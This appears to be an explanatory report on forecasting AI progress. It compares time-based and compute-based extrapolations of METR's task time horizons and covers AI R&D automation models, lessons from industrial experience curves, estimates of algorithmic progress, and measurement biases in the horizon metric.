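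Whitfill and colleagues' value of k is lower than the rough 0.6 implied by the figures from Ho and colleagues. With methods unchanged, ten times the training compute would lengthen the horizon about 2.8-fold instead of fourfold. From this k, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given horizon by about 3.5 each year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Even a model tied to compute that fits the data well therefore leaves the contribution of better methods very uncertain.

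### What slower spending would do to the trend

To produce dates, Whitfill and colleagues measured how fast OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons had grown between 2018 and 2025. The ratio of those growth rates converts any future path of compute into a path of horizons:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

For the future path of compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which the news outlet The Information reported. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the past rate, and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028, then more slowly.

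The model predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models reach the 80% milestone later, so more of the progress toward it happens during the slow period. For example, if the doubling time rose from seven months to 14 in 2028, a milestone three doublings away at that point would arrive 21 months late, and one six doublings away would arrive 42 months late.

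Whitfill and colleagues also tried letting k fall as compute rises, to match the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data. This increased the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven, even though the levelling off is slight and hard to see in the test data.

They present the OpenAI scenario as mainly illustrative, and it starts from the older seven-month doubling time. Joel Becker, who blogs as joelbkr, has since said that the model may underestimate progress, partly because some algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. He now leans towards thinking AI will reach remarkable milestones before any compute slowdown matters. Whitfill has also worked on the feedback from AI labour that the model leaves out. METR's *Notes* lists a July 2026 piece by him and Tom Cunningham on whether AI's contribution to AI research could produce self-sustaining acceleration.

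### Adding AI labour to the equation

Thomas Kwa of METR put AI labour into a model with eight parameters, which he described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In notation that matches the model by Whitfill and colleagues, his equation for better methods is

dA/dt = (H / (1 − f))^μ × F^λ × A^(1 − φ).

H is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. F is compute, which Kwa uses for both training and research. If μ is zero, labour drops out and the equation has the same form as before.

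The term H/(1 − f) follows from assuming that AI does its share of the tasks so quickly that only the human share takes time. When AI can do half the tasks, the researchers concentrate on the other half, which has the same effect as doubling their number. Automating 90% of the tasks is equivalent to having ten times as many researchers, and automating 99% is equivalent to having a hundred times as many.

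A second equation makes automation depend on capability:

f = σ(v(log(A × F) − log G)).

G is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises beyond that point. The two equations form a feedback loop.

Compute still limits the loop because experiments need chips. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges (μ about 0.21, λ about 0.69), going from no automation to 99% multiplies effective labour by 100 but speeds up research only about 2.6-fold. Compute growth of 2.6-fold a year would speed up research as much in about 18 months.

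The starting assumptions largely determine the date. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks, that better methods were improving efficiency fivefold a year, and that compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. Together, the two growth rates mean effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At the midpoints of his ranges for f and v, reaching 99% automation takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute, which would take a little under six years at a constant 13-fold rate. In the full simulation, automation speeds up progress, while harder problems and slower compute growth hold it back. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

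Kwa calls his parameter ranges educated guesses. The predicted date depends most on v (how easily capability turns into automation) and φ (how quickly ideas get harder to find). He also thinks a backtest is probably impossible, because the model mainly describes AI's contribution to AI research, which was very small before 2025.

### The AI Futures Model

Kwa's equations simplify a much larger simulation with 33 parameters, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The paper is from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The simulation's main early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff.

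The model starts from METR's trend. The forecaster guesses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and uses the trend to work out how much effective compute that would take. The simulation then projects compute, human labour and AI's contribution to research, and records when effective compute reaches the required level. It repeats this many times with different parameter values. Progress slows when chips or staff grow more slowly and speeds up with automation.

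By default, the model also assumes that successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, independently of any help from AI researchers. The argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually curve upwards. Switching to a plain exponential trend, with his other settings unchanged, delays Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also uses a doubling time of about four months, the date comes forward to 2030.

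The structure of the equations can matter as much as the data. With typical settings, the group's earlier model gave January 2027 for a similar milestone, and the new one gave December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from a smaller effect of early automation, partly because the earlier model had mishandled diminishing returns to research. Another year came from adding experiment compute as an input, one from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and one from changes to other parameters. The group said that these modelling changes had changed its views more than new evidence had.

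In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had lowered their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. The forecasts moved because of these two changes, neither of which involved compute, since the doubling time comes from a trend fitted to dates.

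In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added other ways to set the requirement. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version with Kokotajlo's settings, uplift is 2 today and would be 20 for an Automated Coder. The value of (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder around May 2028.

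Forecasts based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the methods differ only in how they set the capability an Automated Coder needs. They use the same projections of compute and labour, so an error in those would affect all three.

The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's investigation of Anthropic to calculate that AI's own contribution had sped up progress 1.7-fold, though whether AI was in fact the cause is a separate question. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

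They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold estimate. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers, was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments gave July or September 2027. After weighing these results, all the forecasters expected the milestone in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The February date deserves some caution because it comes from the small share of simulations that matched the estimate, which was very unlikely under the full model.

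### The compute forecast

These models also need a forecast of compute. Training compute has grown fairly regularly over the long run. Epoch AI found that it increased four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, though growth for the largest models slowed to roughly fourfold a year around 2018. Growth estimates for shorter periods are much less precise. For all notable models released after February 2022, the central estimate was 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

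A forecaster in 2020 could have made a reasonable but imprecise forecast of GPT-4's training compute. Using only data from before GPT-3's release, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 operations, those rates imply between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 operations by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25, which is within that range.

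The top of the range is nearly nine times the bottom. If k is 0.45, the forecast horizon differs 2.7-fold from training compute alone. If experiment compute also differed nearly ninefold, the horizon would differ nearly sevenfold under the model by Whitfill and colleagues, which is about 19 months of progress at a doubling time of seven months.

Money limits how long such growth can last. Suppose chips deliver 40% more operations per dollar each year. Spending must then rise 3.2-fold a year for compute to grow 4.5-fold, so a $1 billion training budget would exceed $100 billion after four years. Companies can spend a larger share of their money on training for a while, but not indefinitely. Electricity is also a limit, because power use rises whenever compute grows faster than chip efficiency.

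Forecasters therefore tend to expect slower growth around the end of the decade. OpenAI's spending projections imply a slowdown from about 2028. In Kwa's projection for METR, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold in 2030, and the annual rate falls to 1.25-fold by 2058. AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment and energy among the possible limits, and Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument that longer lead times for new computing capacity will also slow growth.

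These projections go out of date quickly. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said it had not updated its compute and labour series since December 2025. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, already expected more investment than he had in December. The Full Takeoff Model, an earlier compute-based forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, originally predicted artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost everything, in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, both compute and algorithms then improved faster than the model had assumed, and updating those inputs moved the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

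Total compute can also hide a change in how developers use it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, used little compute at first, so developers could increase it very quickly without raising the total much. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't keep up that pace, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, it can't grow faster than the budget. A forecast based only on total compute wouldn't reflect either the rapid growth or the slowdown. The AI Futures Project now calls the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

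The near future is easier to forecast because large data centres take time to build and are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes using satellite images and permits to track their computing capacity, power use and construction schedules. This gives forecasters evidence about how much compute is likely to become available over the next year or two, before any developer has trained a model with it. Forecasters can't yet track construction this way for the 2030s. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate from then on, and the seven-year delay they forecast for reliable month-long tasks depends heavily on that assumption.

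## Can the two be told apart while compute and time rise together?

Training compute and the length of tasks that AI can complete have both grown at fairly steady rates for years. A forecaster can therefore fit the trend in task length to either dates or compute, but the two fits give very different forecasts if growth in compute slows.

### One trend, many explanations

Suppose that y, the logarithm of the time horizon, depends only on compute F:

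y = a + w log F.

The slope w is the percentage rise in the horizon that has accompanied each 1% rise in compute. It can exceed the elasticity k, which holds methods fixed, because w also includes the effect of any better methods that arrived as compute grew. While compute grows at a constant rate g, y is also a straight line in time, with a slope of wg. Past data therefore fit this equation and the time-only model equally well.

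Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the horizon grows 3.3-fold, which matches the familiar seven-month doubling time. Then w is log 3.3 divided by log 4, or about 0.86. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, the driver-based model predicts that the horizon will grow by a factor of 2^0.86, or about 1.8, each year. The time-only model still predicts 3.3. After three years, the horizon is about 6 times its starting length under the driver-based model and 36 times under the time-only model.

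There are also models in between, which give some of the credit to each:

y = a + bt + w log F.

The past record only tells us that b + wg is 1.19 natural-log units a year. Every way of dividing that total fits equally well:

| Credit for the past trend | b | w | Yearly horizon growth if compute only doubles | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to time | 1.19 | 0 | ×3.3 | ×36 |
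| Half to each | 0.60 | 0.43 | ×2.4 | ×15 |
| All to compute | 0 | 0.86 | ×1.8 | ×6 |

Statisticians call this problem collinearity, which means that two explanatory variables move together so closely that a regression can't separate their effects. In practice compute doesn't follow its trend exactly, and only those departures provide information about w. If the correlation between the date and the logarithm of compute is 0.99, the standard error of w is about seven times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. A forecaster would need about 50 times as many AI models to estimate w with the same precision as in the uncorrelated case.

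A slowdown in compute would help tell the two apart, but not immediately. After one year, the forecasts at the top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of only 1.8. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, so the result for one new model could easily favor the wrong forecast. After three years the forecasts differ by a factor of six, which would be much easier to detect.

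### Moore's law and Wright's law

People who forecast industrial costs have had the same problem for decades. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production, which economists also call "experience", is the total number of units ever made. Cost may fall as it grows because manufacturers learn from making things.

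In 1979 Sahal pointed out that the two laws are equivalent if experience grows exponentially. If the logarithm of cost changes by μ a year and the logarithm of experience grows by r, the exponent in Wright's law is

ω = μ / r.

The algebra is the same as for AI, with experience (cumulative production) in place of compute. In the data behind *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, the logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.498 a year while the logarithm of experience rose by 0.582. Sahal's formula, which divides the first rate by the second, gives an exponent of −0.856, and a direct estimate gives −0.849. For solar panels, both methods give −0.38. Anyone who knew the two time trends could have calculated the experience curve without comparing cost with production.

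Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well the laws forecast costs, using 10 to 39 years of annual data on each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Like Farmer and Lafond, they backtested by forecasting known costs from earlier data, but they compared several formulas.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. The errors of Moore's law grew slightly faster as forecasts looked further ahead, but this difference was of borderline statistical significance. Some technologies were much easier to forecast than others, and this variation was about ten times larger than the difference between the laws.

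Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that used both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent that they dropped it from the main comparison. They attributed the errors to overfitting and the difficulty of separating learning from other causes of progress. Collinearity makes both problems worse, because almost any division of the effect between time and production can fit the past data about equally well.

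Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, so the two laws rarely made different predictions. Their near tie therefore doesn't mean that production has no effect on cost. Nagy and colleagues wrote that telling the laws apart would require more cases of non-exponential growth than their database contained.

The backtests also gave Wright's law some advantage because its forecasts used the actual later figures for cumulative production, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* covered 51 technologies and found a slight advantage for production-based forecasts, but that result also depends on knowing later production.

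### Why experience looks so much like time

Production itself often rises and falls, but a running total smooths out the bumps. For beer, the yearly growth rate of production varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, while that of cumulative production varied by less than 2. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* shows how this smoothness affects forecasts. If Wright's law is correct and future production is known, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

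s²(τ + (τ²/m) × r_f² / (r_p² + v²)).

As before, s is the size of the yearly shocks and m is the number of past yearly changes. The average growth rate of experience is r_p in the past and r_f in the future, and v measures how much its past growth varied. If experience always grows at the same rate, v is zero, r_f equals r_p, and the fraction equals one. The formula then becomes the one for a random walk with drift, so knowing about production doesn't improve the forecast.

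Uneven growth makes v larger and the error smaller, because the forecaster has seen how costs respond when production speeds up or slows down. But even if v is as large as r_p, which would be very uneven growth, and future growth matches the past average, a five-year forecast based on five past changes has a standard error only 13% smaller than with perfectly steady growth. Most of the remaining error comes from future shocks.

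Other researchers have reached firmer but opposing conclusions. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* cites a 2008 study by Alberth in which experience curves were vastly better than a time trend. It also cites work by Magee and colleagues on fields where costs fell exponentially, as Moore's law would predict, even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially.

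### When progress pays for its own driver

A correlation between cost and production could also arise because lower prices attract more buyers, so falling costs cause production to rise. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a simple model by the economist William Nordhaus to show how misleading such a correlation can be.

Suppose that costs fall by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production. Demand grows by 10% a year on its own and by another 10% because the product is getting cheaper, so production and experience grow by about 20% a year. Wright's formula then gives an exponent of −10/20, or −0.5, and each doubling of production appears to cut costs by 29%, even though experience has no effect on them.

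AI could have the same problem. More compute produces better models, but better models also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more compute. Even if better methods caused all the progress, the resulting boom could make compute look like the cause. A forecast based on that correlation might do well while the boom lasted, then fail if a chip shortage cut off the supply of compute.

### The Second World War as a natural experiment

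To separate the effects of time and production, economists need production to change for reasons unrelated to cost. This happened during the Second World War, when the US military's orders depended mainly on what it needed for the war, and rose very quickly before levelling off and falling. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car fell more or less continuously throughout.

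Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime data. One covers the labour needed to make aircraft, ships and vehicles, in 152 monthly series. Another gives early and late unit costs for 523 military products, and the last consists of ten indices of contract prices, seven of which they used in their main regressions. Their basic equation was

monthly change in log cost = α + β × monthly change in log experience.

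Here α is the monthly change that happens regardless of production, and β is the effect of experience. In the labour data, experience grew by about 20% a month and β was −0.217, which accounts for a monthly fall of 4.4%. The time trend α accounts for another 2.2%, and together they make up the full 6.6% (all in log units).

| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Share due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
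| Labour per unit | 6.6% | 33% |
| Unit cost by product | 0.8% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that time and experience mattered about equally, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports the same. This is the best evidence either way, because neither law alone accounts for the whole fall in costs.

The labour data support the split most strongly. Adding a time trend to that regression moved β only from −0.253 to −0.217. In the civilian data that Nordhaus studied, adding a time trend could change the estimate more than tenfold.

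The contract prices are much weaker evidence. Giving each price series its own time trend made the estimated effect of experience disappear, although the new estimate was too uncertain to rule out the original one. The split between time and experience also depends on how much experience manufacturers had before the war, which Lafond and colleagues had to estimate. Other plausible assumptions raised time's share to as much as about 70%. Even in wartime, the correlation between time and experience was between 0.59 and 0.86, depending on the dataset.

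There is no particular reason why credit for progress should be divided the same way in AI as in armoured cars. If it were, the middle row of the AI table would apply, and the horizon would become about 15 times longer over three years if compute growth dropped to twofold.

### What could separate compute from time in AI

The simplest way to separate the effect of compute from that of time is to compare models of different sizes that one developer trained using the same methods. They were released at about the same time, so the date can't explain why the larger ones do better. Whitfill and colleagues compared Llama and Qwen models this way and estimated the elasticity k at about 0.45.

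That result narrows the range of forecasts considerably. If compute grows fourfold a year and k is 0.45, training compute alone lengthens the horizon 1.87-fold a year. Better methods must supply the remaining factor of 1.77 to reach 3.3. If compute grows only twofold a year, the direct contribution of compute falls to 1.37-fold.

If better methods keep arriving at the same rate each year, the horizon grows 2.4-fold a year and is 14 times longer after three years. If they slow down in proportion to compute, it grows 1.8-fold a year and is 6 times longer after three years. Comparing models within a family therefore rules out the forecast that it will be 36 times longer, provided that k stays at 0.45. To choose between 6 and 14, a forecaster also needs to know how much algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute.

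Companies with different budgets provide another comparison. In any given month, some train with far more compute than others, so compute varies while the date stays fixed. But the companies also differ in other ways. A rich company can often hire better researchers, in which case the comparison wrongly attributes some of their contribution to compute. A company with weaker methods may spend more on compute to catch up, which makes compute look less useful than it is. Companies also copy each other's methods, so a small company can benefit from experiments that a larger one paid for.

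A sudden change in compute would be more informative, especially if it affected only some companies. As in the war, the cause has to come from outside. A factory accident or an export ban would be suitable, because neither is a response to how quickly AI is improving. A cut by investors disappointed with progress would not be, since slow progress would then have caused the fall in compute. Sudden increases are also useful. Nagy and colleagues note that if solar production suddenly grew faster, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate.

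The change would also have to last. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to adjust to a new rate of compute growth within months, or somewhat longer in a slowdown, but companies then need time to train and release models. Few models have both a published compute figure and a measured horizon, so a brief interruption would probably not show up in the data.

### Algorithmic progress is a remainder

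Nobody measures the overall rate of algorithmic progress directly, so estimates of it are usually whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that remains after economists account for capital and labour. For time horizons, rearranging the growth equation from the previous section gives

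growth of A = (growth of h) / k − growth of F,

where A is the gain from better methods and h is the horizon.

Any error in k therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. With the horizon growing 3.3-fold a year and compute fourfold, a k of 0.45 implies that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given horizon 3.5-fold each year. The reduction is 1.8-fold if k is 0.6 and 13-fold if k is 0.3. If k is 0.86, the growth in compute accounts for all of the growth in the horizon.

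The estimate of algorithmic progress also depends on how fast compute grows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that growth at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. With k at 0.45, using fivefold growth instead of fourfold lowers the estimate from 3.5-fold to 2.8-fold.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Anson Ho. It examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recounts. That is a 2.7-fold saving each year. Later estimates are mostly higher:

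| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly saving in compute | 95% interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | Pretraining performance | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues, best models | Score across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Score across many benchmarks | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |

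*The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives a range of published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things as progress. The 2024 paper covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmarks and time horizons also reflect later stages of training, which became much more important after 2023. Teaching a pretrained model to solve problems step by step may greatly raise its benchmark scores without improving its text prediction.

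The estimate also depends on which models are included. Ho and colleagues get sixfold from the models that set capability records, and ninefold from those that achieve the most for their compute. They exclude distilled models, which learn partly from a stronger model's outputs and can therefore need little training compute of their own. Including them could make methods seem to improve faster, because the stronger model's compute isn't counted in the distilled model's total.

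The value of k also differs between the three Llama families that Ho and colleagues used. On their capability scale, k is 0.18 for the original family, which implies a fivefold yearly saving, and 0.20 for Llama 2, which implies a fourfold one. For Llama 3.1, k is only 0.12, which raises the saving to twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

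These differences strongly affect forecasts that use effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites yearly gains of fourfold from training compute and sixfold from better methods, which multiply to 24-fold, but it uses tenfold as a conservative estimate. Over three years, 24-fold growth would produce almost 14 times as much effective compute as tenfold growth.

### Gains that grow with compute

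All the estimates in the table assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They retrained small language models with older versions of components such as the optimizer, which adjusts the model during training, and measured how much more compute it took to reach the same loss.

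Most of the individual improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together achieved only 7.9-fold, so some of them must overlap. Even after adding estimates for methods they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, whereas the 2024 paper had estimated 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

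Much of the missing gain appeared when the experiments used more compute. They compared transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with an older type called an LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gave 77 times less.

Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the total gain over the LSTM was 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching to transformers and from dividing compute better between larger models and more training text. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, so the 2023 figure depends on a very long extrapolation.

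If the pattern holds, the collinearity problem also affects algorithmic progress. Suppose researchers invent a single new method whose advantage over the old one is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.3. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, the measured gain rises about 53% a year, or nearly 13-fold over six years. A chart of efficiency by date would show steady algorithmic progress even though researchers had invented nothing after the first year.

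The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. A transformer appears to get more efficient every year relative to an LSTM as compute grows, even though it has made no progress relative to an identical transformer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the usual equation, with a single multiplier for better methods, is therefore wrong. In the extreme alternative it offers, better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stopped growing in that model, capability would eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms became. Under less extreme assumptions, a drop to twofold compute growth would still slow the gains from better methods, so the three-year forecast would be closer to 6 than to 14.

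But researchers developed these methods while compute was growing quickly, so they had good reason to look for ones that worked well at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a long compute shortage might lead them to make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. In that case, past data would overstate how much algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth slowed.

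## Can a change in the test look like a change in progress?

Time-only and driver-based models explain the same scores, so a flaw in how people measure capability affects both. The growth that a chart shows has two parts:

growth in the score = stretch of the scale × growth in real capability.

The stretch is how far the score moves for a given improvement. A trend can steepen either because AI is improving faster or because models have reached a part of the scale where the same improvement moves the score further. Plotting scores against compute doesn't remove the problem, because the stretch multiplies both the elasticity k and the growth rate b.

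### When a model outgrows the tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. That was twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, so progress seemed to have sped up sharply. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower one, a difference equal to about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

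The interval is so wide because too few tasks were hard enough. To estimate a horizon, METR needs both successes and failures on tasks about that long. Its longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks level off near the ceiling. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so a line through those scores would suggest that progress had stopped. The time horizon instead becomes erratic near its ceiling and can show a leap as easily as a stall. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

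The lengths of the long tasks are also the least certain. METR's revised suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Collecting better data would be expensive because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Few experienced programmers can spare the weeks such a task takes.

The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update should make it easier to put an upper limit on the strongest models' horizons, but they also mean the newest horizons come from a different test. The update also included more open-ended work, on which the models did poorly. According to Newsroom America, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update's title, from Kinniment and colleagues, describes these capabilities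 as "getting harder to measure". If open-ended tasks came to count for more in a headline measure, the trend could flatten without any slowdown in AI.

### Errors that grow with capability

If METR overestimated every horizon by 50%, the trend line would be too high, but the doubling time would still be right. An error that mostly affects the newest models is more serious because it changes the line's slope, and therefore the doubling time.

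Some of the apparent progress in METR's time horizons came from a regularisation mistake in the fitting procedure, which METR corrected in March 2026. The mistake made the fitted success curves too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

METR then tried other reasonable changes to its analysis, and several had large effects on Opus 4.6:

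| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (after the March correction) | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the 9-hour result, a better record on easy tasks oddly produces a shorter horizon, because a single slope has to fit the whole curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which only a shallow curve can fit. Changing those failures to successes makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

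For the same reason, the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements. METR (2026) warned in January that better performance on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. If both horizons start growing faster at the same time, that is weaker evidence of faster progress than two separate tests would give.

The adjustment for task lengths deals with a subtler bias. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks rated longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models that can do them. METR is very uncertain about the size of the adjustment, which could reduce the strongest models' horizons by anywhere from 0 to 60%. The adjustment made little difference to models before Claude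 Opus 4.5.

The drop from removing public tasks came almost entirely from a few AI research problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

These errors distort short comparisons most. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about three hours on the revised tasks. If Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours six months later, the horizon doubled every three months. With the adjusted figure of 7 hours 38 minutes, it doubled every four and a half months. Over the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the same adjustment only changes the doubling time from 4.7 months to 5.1.

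METR found that most of the alternatives it tried lowered recent 50% horizons but kept them within the published intervals. It still considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

### How long do the tasks really take people?

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without that assumption. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

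But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Most of these changes lengthen or shorten the tasks by roughly similar proportions. If every task takes 40% longer than METR recorded, every model's horizon is also 40% longer, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same.

METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short compared with those for short tasks. This possible bias remains untested because ErnestScribbler did not have the necessary data. If a tenfold increase in recorded length were a twentyfold increase for a person of fixed skill, horizons would be growing about 30% faster on a logarithmic scale than METR's chart shows, and a doubling time of 4.3 months would really be 3.3 months.

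### Equal ratios, unequal steps

METR's formula also assumes that multiplying the length of a task by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve f:

log-odds of success = α − β f(log t).

Here α is the model's ability and β is a slope that all models share. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

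The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line by all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

A flat stretch like this can produce a false acceleration. Suppose ability rises steadily at a rate that would normally lengthen the horizon tenfold each year. The horizon should then take 14 months to grow from 2 minutes to 30. If difficulty rises only a quarter as fast over that range, the same growth takes three and a half months, and then growth seems to slow down again. Models crossed this range between about March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of roughly four minutes, and December 2024, when o1 reached about 40. The end of that period is uncomfortably close to the apparent break in late 2024.

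However, the flat stretch probably doesn't explain the break in METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so METR's straight-line formula comes close to plotting ability on an axis labeled in minutes. The minutes are misleading for models in the flat stretch, but the shape of the trend hardly changes.

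The assumption matters more for forecasts, because nobody knows whether f stays straight beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason it must. If month-long tasks are little harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons will rise sharply even if AI improves at a steady rate. If they are much harder, horizons will stall. Either would look like a trend break to someone extrapolating by date, and like a change in k to someone extrapolating from compute.

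### When the test itself changes

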